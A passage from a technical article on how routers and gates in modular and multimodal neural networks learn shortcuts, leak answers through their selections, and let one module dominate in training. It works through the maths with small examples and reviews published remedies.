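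The variable these routers should follow is whether a query needs the stronger model. Its subject is a plausible proxy, if mathematics and programming queries tend to be hard. To separate the two, Kassem and colleagues used questions from those subjects that the weak model could answer as well as the strong one, including arithmetic with a single operation and beginners' programming exercises. They recorded how often each router still chose the stronger model:

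| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Language-model classifier | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% |

The open-source routers sent almost every easy question to the stronger model, as they would if they routed by subject. They could also have been responding to other cues that mathematics and code share, such as symbols or formatting. The two commercial routers behaved differently, especially on code, but they chose between other pairs of models, so the results are only roughly comparable.

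This shortcut is milder in one respect than following a wrong tag. The stronger model also answers the easy questions correctly, so sending them to it only wastes computation. But these routers had more help than the networks in the earlier sections. Their training data included labels for which model gave the better answer, and they still seem to have learned a proxy.

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes chosen by the router in mixture-of-experts models with other routes through the same frozen model that used the same amount of compute. On tokens where the model was confident, the router's preferences agreed well with which routes gave a lower loss. On the "fragile" tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, its preferences were uninformative, although better routes consistently existed. The pattern held in four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B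 and GPT-OSS-20B. This is another case in which good agreement on easy inputs could hide failures on a smaller, more important set, though it does not identify a particular proxy.

### When the choice contains the answer

The router can still get every answer right if we replace both modules with ones that ignore the clip. Module A now always emits 0 (for "no") and module B always emits 1 (for "yes"). The router works out the answer by itself and picks the module that emits it. If 80% of the correct answers are 0, the average weights are 0.80 and 0.20, the same as under learned routing. The weights also vary from input to input, and removing either module would lower accuracy.

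The counterfactual definition excludes this router only because it requires z to determine which module has the right *information*, and a message that never changes has no information about the clip. The router otherwise seems to meet the definition, since the answer itself determines which module is right and the weights follow the answer perfectly.

Information theory offers a way to express the difference. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the number of bits that knowing X provides about Y. What the output module learns about the correct answer Y from the router's choice and the chosen message together splits into two parts:

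I(Y; choice, message) = I(Y; choice) + I(Y; message | choice)

The last term is the information that the message adds once the choice is known. With equally common answers, the total is 1 bit in both networks, but all of it comes from the message under learned routing on the clips and from the choice with the constant modules. Real networks can fall anywhere in between. But a choice that predicts the answer doesn't prove that there is a code. If barking dogs were usually easier to hear than to see, a router that simply picked the clearer module would tend to pick sound for dogs, so its choice would also help predict the answer.

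The idea comes from research on explanation methods. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies pairs of networks trained together, in which a selector picks the most important parts of an input and a predictor classifies the input from those parts alone. On images of handwritten digits, a method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while passing on a single pixel per image. One pixel's brightness could not identify a digit that well. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode. The paper also proves that such codes can be optimal. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and training penalises larger selections, the best solution selects at most one feature.

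Their test, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on random selections of pixels. Random positions say nothing about the digit, so this predictor cannot learn the code and has to rely on the pixel values. It then classifies the images using the original selector's choices:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
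| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. REAL-X is their remedy, and it trains its predictor on random selections from the start.

The same paper describes a more innocent way for a choice to convey information. In some patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means that heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. With a normal level, a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin is z in this example. A selector can pass on the right image and leave out the troponin value, because the choice of image already reveals it. In synthetic tests with a variable of this kind, the three jointly trained methods included it in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always included it. This omission is serious in an explanation, but in a composed network, using z to choose a module without passing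 z on is ordinary routing.

Later work found limits to EVAL-X. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding as a conditional dependence in which the fact that a selection was made still helps to predict the label once the selected values are known. They proved that EVAL-X and two similar scores do not reliably rank selections without encoding above selections with it, and they developed STRIPE-X, a score that does. A drop like the one from 96.0% to 11.4% is still strong evidence of a code, but a good EVAL-X score does not rule one out.

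Learned routing also produces this dependence, so their definition needs care when applied to modules. When A answers "yes" on a clip, it is right with probability 0.90. If the router also picked A, the probability rises to 1.00, because the router picks A only when the picture is intact. A researcher therefore also has to take z into account to distinguish a choice that encodes the answer from one that indicates which module is informed.

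### Codes in selected text

Models that select words have the same problem. In selective rationalization, a generator picks a short part of a text, called a rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from that part. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a failure called degeneration. For example, the generator might select only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then classify every review correctly from the word's position. The rationale is as short as possible, but it doesn't explain why the review is positive or negative.

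The paper's remedy adds a third network that tries to classify the text from the words left out. If it succeeds, training penalises the generator for leaving out useful evidence. The constant modules suggest why this check would need changing for a composed network. With constant modules, the unselected module has no evidence either, because only the router has used the clip.

Degeneration is still a problem in practice. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports it in most cases, usually through the position of the selected sentence and often at the start of the document. The researchers therefore compared the positions of the selections for each class and discarded versions of the model in which they differed too much. The same check is easy to run on a router by tabulating its choices for each correct answer. A difference means that the router could be encoding the answer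 in its choices, but a router that isn't doing so could also show one.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that spurious correlations can arise in this kind of system even when the dataset is clean. A proxy cue such as the tag can mislead the router only if it is in the files, but a code can use a feature that has no relation to the label in the data. The first word of a review need not be related to its sentiment, because the generator creates the relation by choosing when to select that word. Cleaning the data therefore cannot prevent such a code, though pairing the generator with a predictor trained elsewhere would break it.

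A router in a large model can encode a lot of information in its choice of experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, activates four of 128 experts per token, which gives about 10.7 million possible selections in each layer, enough to encode about 23 bits. In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from expert selections alone.

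### When the message contains the answer

A shortcut can also leave the weights correct. Suppose the modules in the video network also receive the question, and the designers want A to report what is on the screen, such as a dog, so that the output module can work out the answer. A may instead work out "yes" itself and send only that. The router still picks the module with the intact track, and the accuracy is still 1.00. No measurement of the weights could detect the difference. Only an experiment on the message itself can show whether the output module computed the answer or relayed it. Whether a network uses its messages is also separate from how it weights them. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), models trained with equal, fixed weights still used the content of their modules' messages.

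Researchers have studied this problem most closely in concept bottleneck models. These networks score a list of human-chosen concepts, such as "fur" or "tail", then predict a label from the scores, so a person can correct a wrong score and see the prediction change. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains how the scores can carry information beyond the concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts cannot separate them. But the network can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the part that predicts the label can then tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

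Suppose the network would otherwise score both concepts at 0.97, but lowers one to 0.95 to signal the label. The loss on that concept rises by ln(0.97 / 0.95), or about 0.02 nats. If the signal raises the probability of the right label from 0.5 to nearly 1, the loss on the label falls by almost 0.69 nats. The signal therefore reduces the total loss unless training weights the concepts more than 30 times as heavily as the label. If a user then corrects "fur" to exactly 1, the signal is lost and the prediction may get worse. Havasi and colleagues recommend passing on only yes-or-no concepts, which cannot hold such small differences, and adding a separate channel for whatever the concepts leave out.

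Uninformative and even empty concepts can leak, according to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a network that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" in order to predict "male". Because leakage does not lower accuracy, that paper measures it by predicting the label from the least relevant concepts. If the network's scores for these concepts predict the label better than their true values do, the scores contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

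Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign, provided training also requires good predictions after a user has set all the concepts. He defines task leakage as a case where a concept's representation provides more information about the label than the true concept does. Cats and dogs both have fur, so the true concept "fur" provides 0 bits about which of the two an animal is, and any such information in the score for "fur" is leakage. Leakage can be useful because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If the list omits "scales", a network without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles. He also objects to treating leakage and shortcut learning as the same thing, since shortcuts occur in all kinds of neural networks.

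That objection seems right for composed networks. A message that contains the finished answer could keep working under every change that matters. It is a shortcut only if the answer should have depended on something the module did not take into account, such as a question that arrives later. Designers who train a network only on final answers may never have decided what each message should contain.

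### Two hard cases

Suppose the recorder writes the tag itself and never makes a mistake, in training or afterwards. Following the tag then gives an accuracy of 1.00, and no conflict cases occur. This is still not learned routing by the counterfactual definition, because editing the tag by hand would change the weights. It is a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition only if it fails some relevant test, and in normal use there is no such test.

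*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives a natural example of such a cue. Tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing one would not change the other, so statisticians would call the correlation spurious, yet a model could use brightness to predict tides fairly well as long as the moon keeps its orbit.

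The perfect tag also shows a limit of the counterfactual definition. No router has direct access to z, so one that appears to follow the intact track must rely on some sign of which track is intact, such as hiss in the sound. Replacing the noisy sound with clear speech from another clip would leave the track just as useless, but a router that relies on hiss would miss the change. Claims of learned routing therefore hold only over a stated range of changes. Noise in the track is a better sign than the tag because it is part of what makes the track useless, so fewer changes can separate it from z.

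A fixed preference can also be the best available rule. Suppose the files have no tags and the router cannot examine the tracks. Always choosing A then gives an accuracy of 0.90, and no other rule does better. A router that chose A at random 80% of the time would match the share of clips with an intact picture, but it would be less accurate than one that always chose A. It would pick the informed module only 0.80 · 0.80 + 0.20 · 0.20 = 68% of the time and have an accuracy of 0.84.

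Real designs can impose such limits. The gate in Flamant and colleagues' pair of language models does not take the incoming message into account, so it may be unable to distinguish a good message from a bad one at any one step. Training can also settle on a fixed preference when a better rule is available, for instance because the output module learns to use one module sooner than the other. A researcher cannot distinguish these cases from the weights alone and has to check whether the router's input contained any usable sign of z.

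### Mechanism or intended task

These cases raise the question of whether "shortcut" describes how a network works or how its behaviour compares with what someone wanted. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* supports the first reading, because it characterises a model by how its output responds to single changes in the process that generates the data. Two researchers with different aims would get the same result if they edited the tag and checked whether the weights moved, so the result is a fact about the network.

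On the other view, that fact is a fault only relative to a purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on features that are not relevant to the task as intended. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that their star-and-moon network could not have inferred it from the training images.

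Bell and Wang found that researchers judge correlations by several different standards. They reviewed 287 papers on the subject, many of which used more than one:

| Standard for an acceptable correlation | Papers |
|---|---|
| It holds on new data | 126 (44%) |
| It is relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It does no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| A human would use it | 53 (18%) |
| It is causal | 12 (4%) |

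Even the most common standard requires someone to decide which changes count, because no rule can hold on every possible set of new data.

Suppose two customers buy the same video network, whose router follows the tag. One wants answers based on whichever track is intact, so for that customer the router is taking a shortcut. The other is an archive whose staff use the tag to mark the track they want consulted. For the archive, the tag is z, the variable that should determine the choice of module, and the same router with the same parameters has learned routing. An experiment can show that the weights follow the tag, but someone must specify z before the router's behavior can be classified as learned routing or a shortcut.

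## How training makes one module dominate

A fixed preference is probably the easiest shortcut for training to produce, because the router doesn't have to use the input. The favoured module may be more reliable, or it may have produced larger outputs, started training earlier or had luckier initial values. The final weights can look the same in all these cases.

### Reliability

Suppose two modules estimate the same quantity s. A's message is s plus an error with variance σ_A², B's is s plus an error with variance σ_B², and both errors average zero. The correlation between the errors is ρ. The output module computes w · A + (1 − w) · B, and the variance of its error is

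V(w) = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_B

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on A:

w = (σ_B² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

If A and B have error variances of 1 and 4 and their errors are uncorrelated, w = 4 / 5, so A gets a weight of 0.8 and B gets 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the term ρσ_Aσ_B equals 0.5 · 1 · 2 = 1, and w = (4 − 1) / (5 − 2) = 1, so B gets no weight.

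| Correlation of errors | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error variance | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

In the middle row, B is still informative on its own. If s has a variance of 4, B's message has a correlation of 0.71 with it. But B's error is A's error plus independent noise with a variance of 3, so B is a degraded copy of A and adds no information to it. In the last row, B's error reveals part of A's error, which the output module subtracts by giving B a negative weight. Softmax gates cannot go below zero, so a network that uses them would approach weights of 1 and 0 instead.

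A linear output module trained on squared error with enough data will reach these weights from any starting point. This preference is therefore the correct response to the data, provided each module's reliability is constant across inputs. If reliability varies, a gate that adjusts the weights for each input can do better.

### Scale

Now suppose both modules send the same signal without noise, but A's message is 2s and B's is s. The output is a · 2s + b · s, and the target is s. Any pair of weights with 2a + b = 1 fits the target exactly, including a = 0.5 with b = 0, and a = 0 with b = 1. Which of these solutions the network learns therefore depends on the training method, not the data.

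Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error times the message that the weight multiplies. A's message is always twice as large, so a always takes steps twice as large as b. Starting from zero, with a learning rate of 0.1 and s² averaging 1, training goes as follows:

| Step | a | b | A's contribution (2a) | B's contribution (b) | Share of s still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
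| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Message size counts twice, once in the weight and once in the message itself, so a 2 to 1 ratio in size becomes 4 to 1 in contribution. This gives the same 0.8 and 0.2 split as the first example, but here B is exactly as informative as A.

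Small changes to the procedure change the split. Adam, a common optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, would move a and b by equal steps and end at contributions of about 0.67 and 0.33. Rescaling both messages to the same length before training would give 0.5 and 0.5. Neither change would affect the split in the reliability example for long, because only one pair of weights is best there.

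### Order

A module that starts training earlier removes the error that a later one would learn from. Suppose both messages equal s and A trains alone until its contribution is 0.9. When B is then connected, the two modules share the remaining 0.1 equally and finish at 0.95 and 0.05. If they had started together, each would have finished at 0.5. If A trains to completion first, B's gradient is zero and B never contributes.

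A late module, B, can still learn what the first module, A, lacks. If the target is u + v and A's message contains only u, the remaining error is v, and B will learn to supply it. But B will not learn to supply u, even if its input contains u, so the network has no other source of u if A fails.

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *BalanceBenchmark* that classifiers behave similarly even when no module has a head start. Every encoder's gradient contains the factor p − 1, where p is the probability that the whole network assigns to the right answer. Before training, with two possible answers, p = 0.5 and the factor has size 0.5. Once A alone has raised the right answer's score 3 points above the other's, p = 0.95 and the size falls to 0.05. B's encoder then receives about a tenth of its original gradient, however much it still has to learn.

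*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) studied the effect of early training on pairs of camera views, which were the same kind of input and equally informative. Early training still affected how the network later used the two views. The paper suggests that pre-training on one modality (a kind of input, such as text) and adding others afterwards produces representations that miss information available only from the combination. This does not always happen. For example, the two frozen language models that Bansal and colleagues joined could together do sums that neither could do alone.

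### Depth and the one-module phase

So far the modules' messages have been fixed. When the modules also train, small differences in how fast they learn can grow into long delays. *A Theory of Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Learning* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2023), which later appeared as *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, gives the clearest account. It studies networks without nonlinearities, in which two inputs pass through separate layers and then join. It uses "unimodal bias" to mean learning from different inputs at different times.

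In the simplest version, each input passes through its own layer, and the two are combined at the output. Each input's total weight is the product of two trained factors, and the gradient on each factor is multiplied by the other. When both factors start near zero, their gradients are small at first, and growth is exponential instead of steady. The unnormalized correlation between the input and the target sets the growth rate. For A, this is c_A, the average of y · x_A.

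If the target is y = x_A + x_B, and the inputs are unrelated and have variances of 4 and 1, then c_A = 4 and c_B = 1.

1. Both sets of weights start at a size of, say, 0.0001.
2. A's weights grow four times as fast in exponential terms. By the time they have grown 10,000-fold, to a size of 1, B's have grown only tenfold, to 0.001.
3. A now fits everything it can, and the loss stops falling. The network lingers near a saddle, a point where the loss is almost flat although it is not at its minimum.
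4. B's weights keep growing at their own slow rate and finally take off after four times as long as A's did.

Zhang and colleagues derive the general ratio of the two times. For this target, with correlated inputs allowed, it is

t_B / t_A = 1 + (σ_A² / σ_B² − 1) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is now the correlation between the inputs themselves. With variances of 4 and 1, the ratio is 4 at ρ = 0, 5 at ρ = 0.5 and about 17 at ρ = 0.9. As the inputs become copies of each other, it goes to infinity, and the network never learns to use B. The two copies of one signal that ended at 0.8 and 0.2 in a single trained layer would therefore end close to 1 and 0 here.

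Correlation also distorts A's weight during the delay. At ρ = 0.5, the weight settles at 1.25 instead of the correct value of 1, because A substitutes for the part of B that it can predict. The weight returns to 1 after the network learns B. An experimenter who stopped training before then would attribute some of B's contribution to A.

The input that the network learns first need not be the more useful one. Zhang and colleagues call this a "superficial modality preference". Their example is the target y = x_A + 4x_B, with unrelated inputs of variances 9 and 1:

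| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning (weight × variance) | 1 · 9 = 9 | 4 · 1 = 4 |
| Variance of the target explained (weight² × variance) | 1 · 9 = 9 | 16 · 1 = 16 |

The network learns A first, although A explains only 36% of the target's variance and B explains 64%. This happens because how fast the network learns an input depends on the input's weight in the target, while how much variance the input explains depends on the square of that weight. If the target is x_A + 3x_B and the variances of x_A and x_B are 16 and 1, the network learns the more useful input first.

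In this linear setting, the delay ends with enough data and training time, unless one input duplicates the other. The delay can leave a permanent preference if training stops early, or if the network has enough parameters to fit the training examples before it has learned from B. It is less certain how much of this carries over to ordinary networks. The predicted delays matched simulations of two-layer networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinearity, but only for linear targets.

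A test on handwritten digits agreed qualitatively with the theory. Each example had two images, one of which might be noisy, and the networks first learned the source that was corrupted less often. In fully connected networks, the second source took 1.30 times as long to learn as the first with the shallowest joining point and 6.38 times as long with the deepest. In convolutional networks, this ratio ranged only from 1.04 to 2.53.

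Joining the inputs early removes the delay in the linear case, but it can cause other problems. In one nonlinear task, the target combined a linear function of one input with an exclusive-or of two values in the other. Networks that joined the inputs late always learned the task, while those that joined them early sometimes got stuck using only the linear input.

### Routing collapse

A gate adds a feedback loop because it multiplies both a module's output and the gradient the module receives. With gates of 0.55 and 0.45, module A receives a gradient 22% larger than module B's. A improves faster, so the router learns to give it more weight, which increases its gradient further.

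An invented router shows how quickly this can run away. Let it send each token to one of two modules, choosing A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's lead in score. Suppose that each round of training increases d by twice the difference between the two modules' shares of the tokens, since the module with more practice improves more. Starting from d = 0.2, A's share goes

55% → 60% → 69% → 82% → 95% → 99%

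Nothing about the tokens or the modules' designs favoured A. An exact 50/50 split would have lasted, but even the smallest lead grows. The collapse also sustains itself, because a module that gets no tokens gets no gradient, and the router receives no signal that the module could have improved. Load-balancing penalties in mixtures of experts are meant to counter this tendency.

The loop doesn't always end in collapse. If modules A and B, with soft gates of 0.55 and 0.45, learn a single constant target from zero, A's contribution reaches only about 0.6 before the error reaches zero and both modules stop changing. Collapse requires a task where error persists, or a router that leaves some modules out entirely. Modules that specialise in different inputs can also break the loop, because the router then performs better by using both.

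### Identical inputs, unequal use

If such accidents of training matter, a network should develop a preference even between two identical inputs. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, using networks with one branch per input and connections through which each branch rescaled the other's features. To measure how much a branch relied on the other input, they replaced what it received from the other branch with an average over the training set and recorded the relative drop in accuracy. The difference between the two branches' drops is an imbalance score between −1 and 1.

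They trained 80 networks on handwritten digits, 27 on views of three-dimensional objects and 60 on videos of hand gestures, varying the starting values and learning rates. They then repeated the runs with two copies of one input. Many of these networks relied much more on one copy than the other, but their imbalance scores were symmetric around zero, so each copy was favored about equally often. With two different inputs, the average imbalance score was about 0.3 for the digits, 0.1 for the objects and 0.4 for the gestures.

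A single network that relies mostly on one input is thus poor evidence that its inputs differ in value. The average over many runs is much better evidence, but it shows only that one input has a systematic advantage, which could be that the network learns from it faster rather than that it carries more information. Wu and colleagues favour the first explanation. Their "greedy learner hypothesis" is that a network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the others. In one gesture network, adding depth images accounted for 63% of the colour branch's accuracy, while adding colour images accounted for 1% of the depth branch's.

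The harm is clearest on the digits. One input was a grey image and the other a coloured image whose colour predicted the digit well in training but only weakly in validation. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99%, and one trained on the coloured images alone reached 41%. The network trained on both reached 45%, so it had mostly relied on the colour. Wu and colleagues tracked how fast each branch was learning and gave extra training steps to the slower one, which raised accuracy to 91%. The gains were smaller on the objects (1.3 points) and the gestures (0.4 to 0.6 points), where nobody had added a misleading cue.

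### Modality competition

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that chance can decide which module dominates. Their theorem covers a network that scores K classes by adding the outputs of two one-layer encoders. For each class, each modality has one feature to detect, and in a small fraction μ of examples that feature is too weak to be useful. Weights start at small random values, and the encoders' activation function is very flat near zero.

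The flatness drives the competition. If Γ is the strength with which an encoder detects a feature, each step adds an amount proportional to Γ^(q−1), with q at least 3. With q = 3 and starting strengths of 0.0011 for modality A and 0.0010 for modality B, B's detector has reached only about 0.011 by the time A's reaches 1, so A's lead has grown from 10% to about ninetyfold. A then fits the training examples, the error disappears, and B's detector stays weak.

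After training, the network makes no errors on the training set, but with high probability at least one encoder has learned poorly. The stronger modality is more likely to come out ahead, though the weaker one always has some chance. If p_A and p_B are the chances of each, the error of the joint network on new data is approximately

p_A · μ_A + p_B · μ_B

With chances of 0.7 and 0.3 and weak features in 2% and 10% of examples, the error is 4.4%. A network trained on A alone would have an error of 2%, so adding B increased the error.

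The theorem guarantees less than the paper's commentary implies. It shows that the losing encoder's error is at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and the paper likens this to random guessing. But with 100 classes, 1/K is an error of 1%, while random guessing has an error of 99%. The bound is still far above the error of an encoder trained alone, which in the theorem shrinks faster than 1/K as K grows.

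In the proof, the image and text compete separately for each class, so one network may rely on the image for some classes and on the text for others. In an experiment with product listings, the image encoder taken from the joint network had zero accuracy on some classes, such as "fabric", that an image-only network could partly recognise. Each source's contribution in such a network varies from input to input, as it would under learned routing, but it depends on the class and the random starting values rather than on which source is informative.

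### How large the effect is

These theories assume very simple networks. Comparisons on real data suggest that joint training usually reduces performance moderately, and sometimes by a lot. Xu and colleagues tested 17 balancing methods on seven datasets under shared settings. The baseline concatenated the encoders' messages and trained only on the final answer.

| Dataset | Best single modality | Joint baseline | Best of 17 remedies |
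|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotion; sound, video) | 59.4% | 65.5% | 80.0% |
| KineticsSounds (actions; sound, video) | 55.1% | 65.6% | 74.6% |
| UCF-101 (actions; colour, motion) | 78.6% | 81.8% | 86.9% |
| VGGSound (events; sound, video) | 41.3% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment; sound, video, text) | 80.6% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| BalancedAV (events; sound, video) | 65.3% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Food-101 (recipes; text, image) | 86.2% | 91.7% | 93.2% |

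The joint baseline was worse than the best single modality only on CMU-MOSEI, so this failure was an exception in these tests. The stronger claim that joint training fails to beat one modality recurs in this literature, though *Confidence Falls Short* (2026) limits it to "certain scenarios". The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of the remedies, because it uses the best of the 17 on each dataset.

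Modules that never train together cannot compete, so comparing joint training with an ensemble of separately trained encoders gives another estimate of how much competition hurts performance. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison over five runs in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*. On UCF-101, joint training reached 79.3% and the ensemble 83.6%. The ensemble was also ahead by 2.3 points on CREMA-D and by 0.8 or 4.0 points on Kinetics-Sounds, depending on the type of encoder, but slightly behind on CMU-MOSEI.

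Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of information in the data. As expected from the scale and order examples, joint training underuses redundant information, which either module could supply. An ensemble cannot use synergistic information, which exists only when the modules' inputs are combined. On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, the joint network scored 67.7% and the ensemble 58.0%.

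*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports a more extreme result on a synthetic version of the ImageNet image collection with three modalities. In one setting, the strongest modality had 99% of the data and the other two had 1% each. The strongest encoder scored 74.4% when trained alone but only 2.6% inside the joint network, while the two weak encoders scored about 6% to 7% either way. The paper suggests that the joint network reached zero training loss before any encoder had learned useful features. If so, an easy fit can keep even the module with nearly all the information from learning, and joint training can fail without the best module dominating.

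*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) reports that researchers have observed models relying on only some of their modalities across many ways of combining them, so changing the combination rule alone is unlikely to prevent this.

### Remedies

Most remedies interrupt one of the routes above. OGM, a method from Peng and colleagues, shrinks the gradient of whichever encoder is ahead. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) does this mainly early in training, when the weaker modality is expected to lose the most. Other methods hide or drop the dominant module's features part of the time, or resample the data to strengthen the weak one.

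Another group of methods adds a separate loss for each module's own prediction. Each module then keeps a training signal even after the other has made the combined answer correct, which directly addresses the order effect. One such method, MMPareto, was the best on three of the seven datasets in the table, including CREMA-D. Slowing the dominant module's training seems to help less. OGM, which does this, gained 2.3 points on CREMA-D in Xu and colleagues' tests, and between 0.1 and 0.6 points over joint training in Yang and colleagues' tests.

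Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, concentrate on the module that is furthest behind. They add this term to the main loss:

λ · max_k (L_k − L_k*)

Here L_k is the loss of module k's own prediction, L_k* is the lowest loss it could reach alone, and λ sets the term's strength. In the superficial-preference example, B would fall behind at first, the term would apply only to B, and B's weights would start growing early. The method's balancing step took as little as about a twentieth of the computing time that competing methods needed for theirs.

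Better encoders do not guarantee better weighting. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) argues that balancing methods address only the undertrained encoders and do not correct the finished model's bias towards one modality. A network could have two well-trained modules and still weight one more heavily because its readout formed while the other was weak.

### When imbalance is the right response

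Unequal weights were the right choice in the reliability example, even though the word "imbalance" suggests a fault. When the errors are unrelated, equal weights give an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using A alone. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, built a training method on this reasoning. They derive the rule that weights should be inversely proportional to variance, then adjust each encoder's gradient to move the network towards that ratio.

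They first present a test on CREMA-D in which they multiplied the audio branch's gradient by five. Accuracy rose, although that branch was already ahead in the joint network and, on the usual account, speeding it up should have done harm. On AVE, another set of video clips, accuracy was 62.2% with sound alone and 31.4% with images alone. Three methods that slow the leading branch or speed up the lagging one lowered accuracy there from 66.2% to between 63.6% and 65.6%. The method of Wei and colleagues raised it to 72.9%, and raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 58.8% to 76.6%.

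The argument is sound in principle, but the derivation leaves out the correlation between the modules' errors. Modules trained on the same labels and clips probably share many errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the prescribed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give an error variance of 1.12, against 1.00 for using A alone. The paper also estimates variance from how spread out a module's predicted probabilities are, so a module that is confidently wrong would count as reliable. The paper acknowledges that this estimate may be imperfect.

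Part of the improvement came from the method's separate loss for each module. On CREMA-D, that loss alone raised accuracy to 67.2%, the unequal gradients alone raised it to 70.2%, and the two together raised it to 74.5%. The rest of the improvement came from a final adjustment that keeps any encoder's gradient from vanishing. Unequal weights are compatible with training every module thoroughly, and the best results here came from doing both.

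Xu and colleagues reached a similar view by varying the strength of two balancing methods on CREMA-D. They measured each modality's share of the accuracy with the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding a modality over every order in which the modalities can be added. Reducing the imbalance improved accuracy up to a point, after which further balancing lowered it, sometimes below the baseline. They attribute this drop to modalities containing different amounts of information.

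The right degree of imbalance is hard to know in advance because it depends on more than the dataset. On CREMA-D, Wei and colleagues found images more informative than sound when each was used alone (62.2% versus 57.3%), while Xu and colleagues found sound slightly more informative (59.4% versus 58.1%).

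## Which training data produce input-dependent routing

Training data must meet more conditions to produce input-dependent routing than to produce a fixed preference. The modules must disagree on some training inputs, or the choice between them makes no difference to the answer. The router's input must contain a cue that indicates which module is right. The rarer case, such as clips with intact sound in the video example, must appear often enough to affect the router. The cue must not coincide too closely with an easier cue, such as the file's tag.

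### The signal that trains a router

The video network shows how strong each of these effects is. Let it combine its modules with soft gates, g for A (the picture) and 1 − g for B (the sound), and let each module send +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The loss L is half the squared difference between the combined output y and the correct answer. *Router Drift Control* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning in mixtures of experts, derives how the loss changes with a module's score before the softmax. For two modules, the result is the earlier derivative for a gate, multiplied by g · (1 − g):

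dL/dz_A = g · (1 − g) · (∂L/∂y) · (E_A − E_B)

When the modules agree, E_A − E_B is zero, so the clip doesn't train the router, even if both modules are wrong. When they disagree and the gates are equal, y is 0, ∂L/∂y has size 1 and the messages differ by 2, so the derivative has size 0.25 · 1 · 2 = 0.5. The average size of the derivative over all clips is therefore 0.5 times the share of clips on which the modules disagree.

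In the original example, the guessing module disagrees with the informed one on half the clips, so the average signal is 0.25. If the questions were so easy to guess that the modules disagreed on only 1% of clips, the average signal would be 0.005, fifty times weaker.

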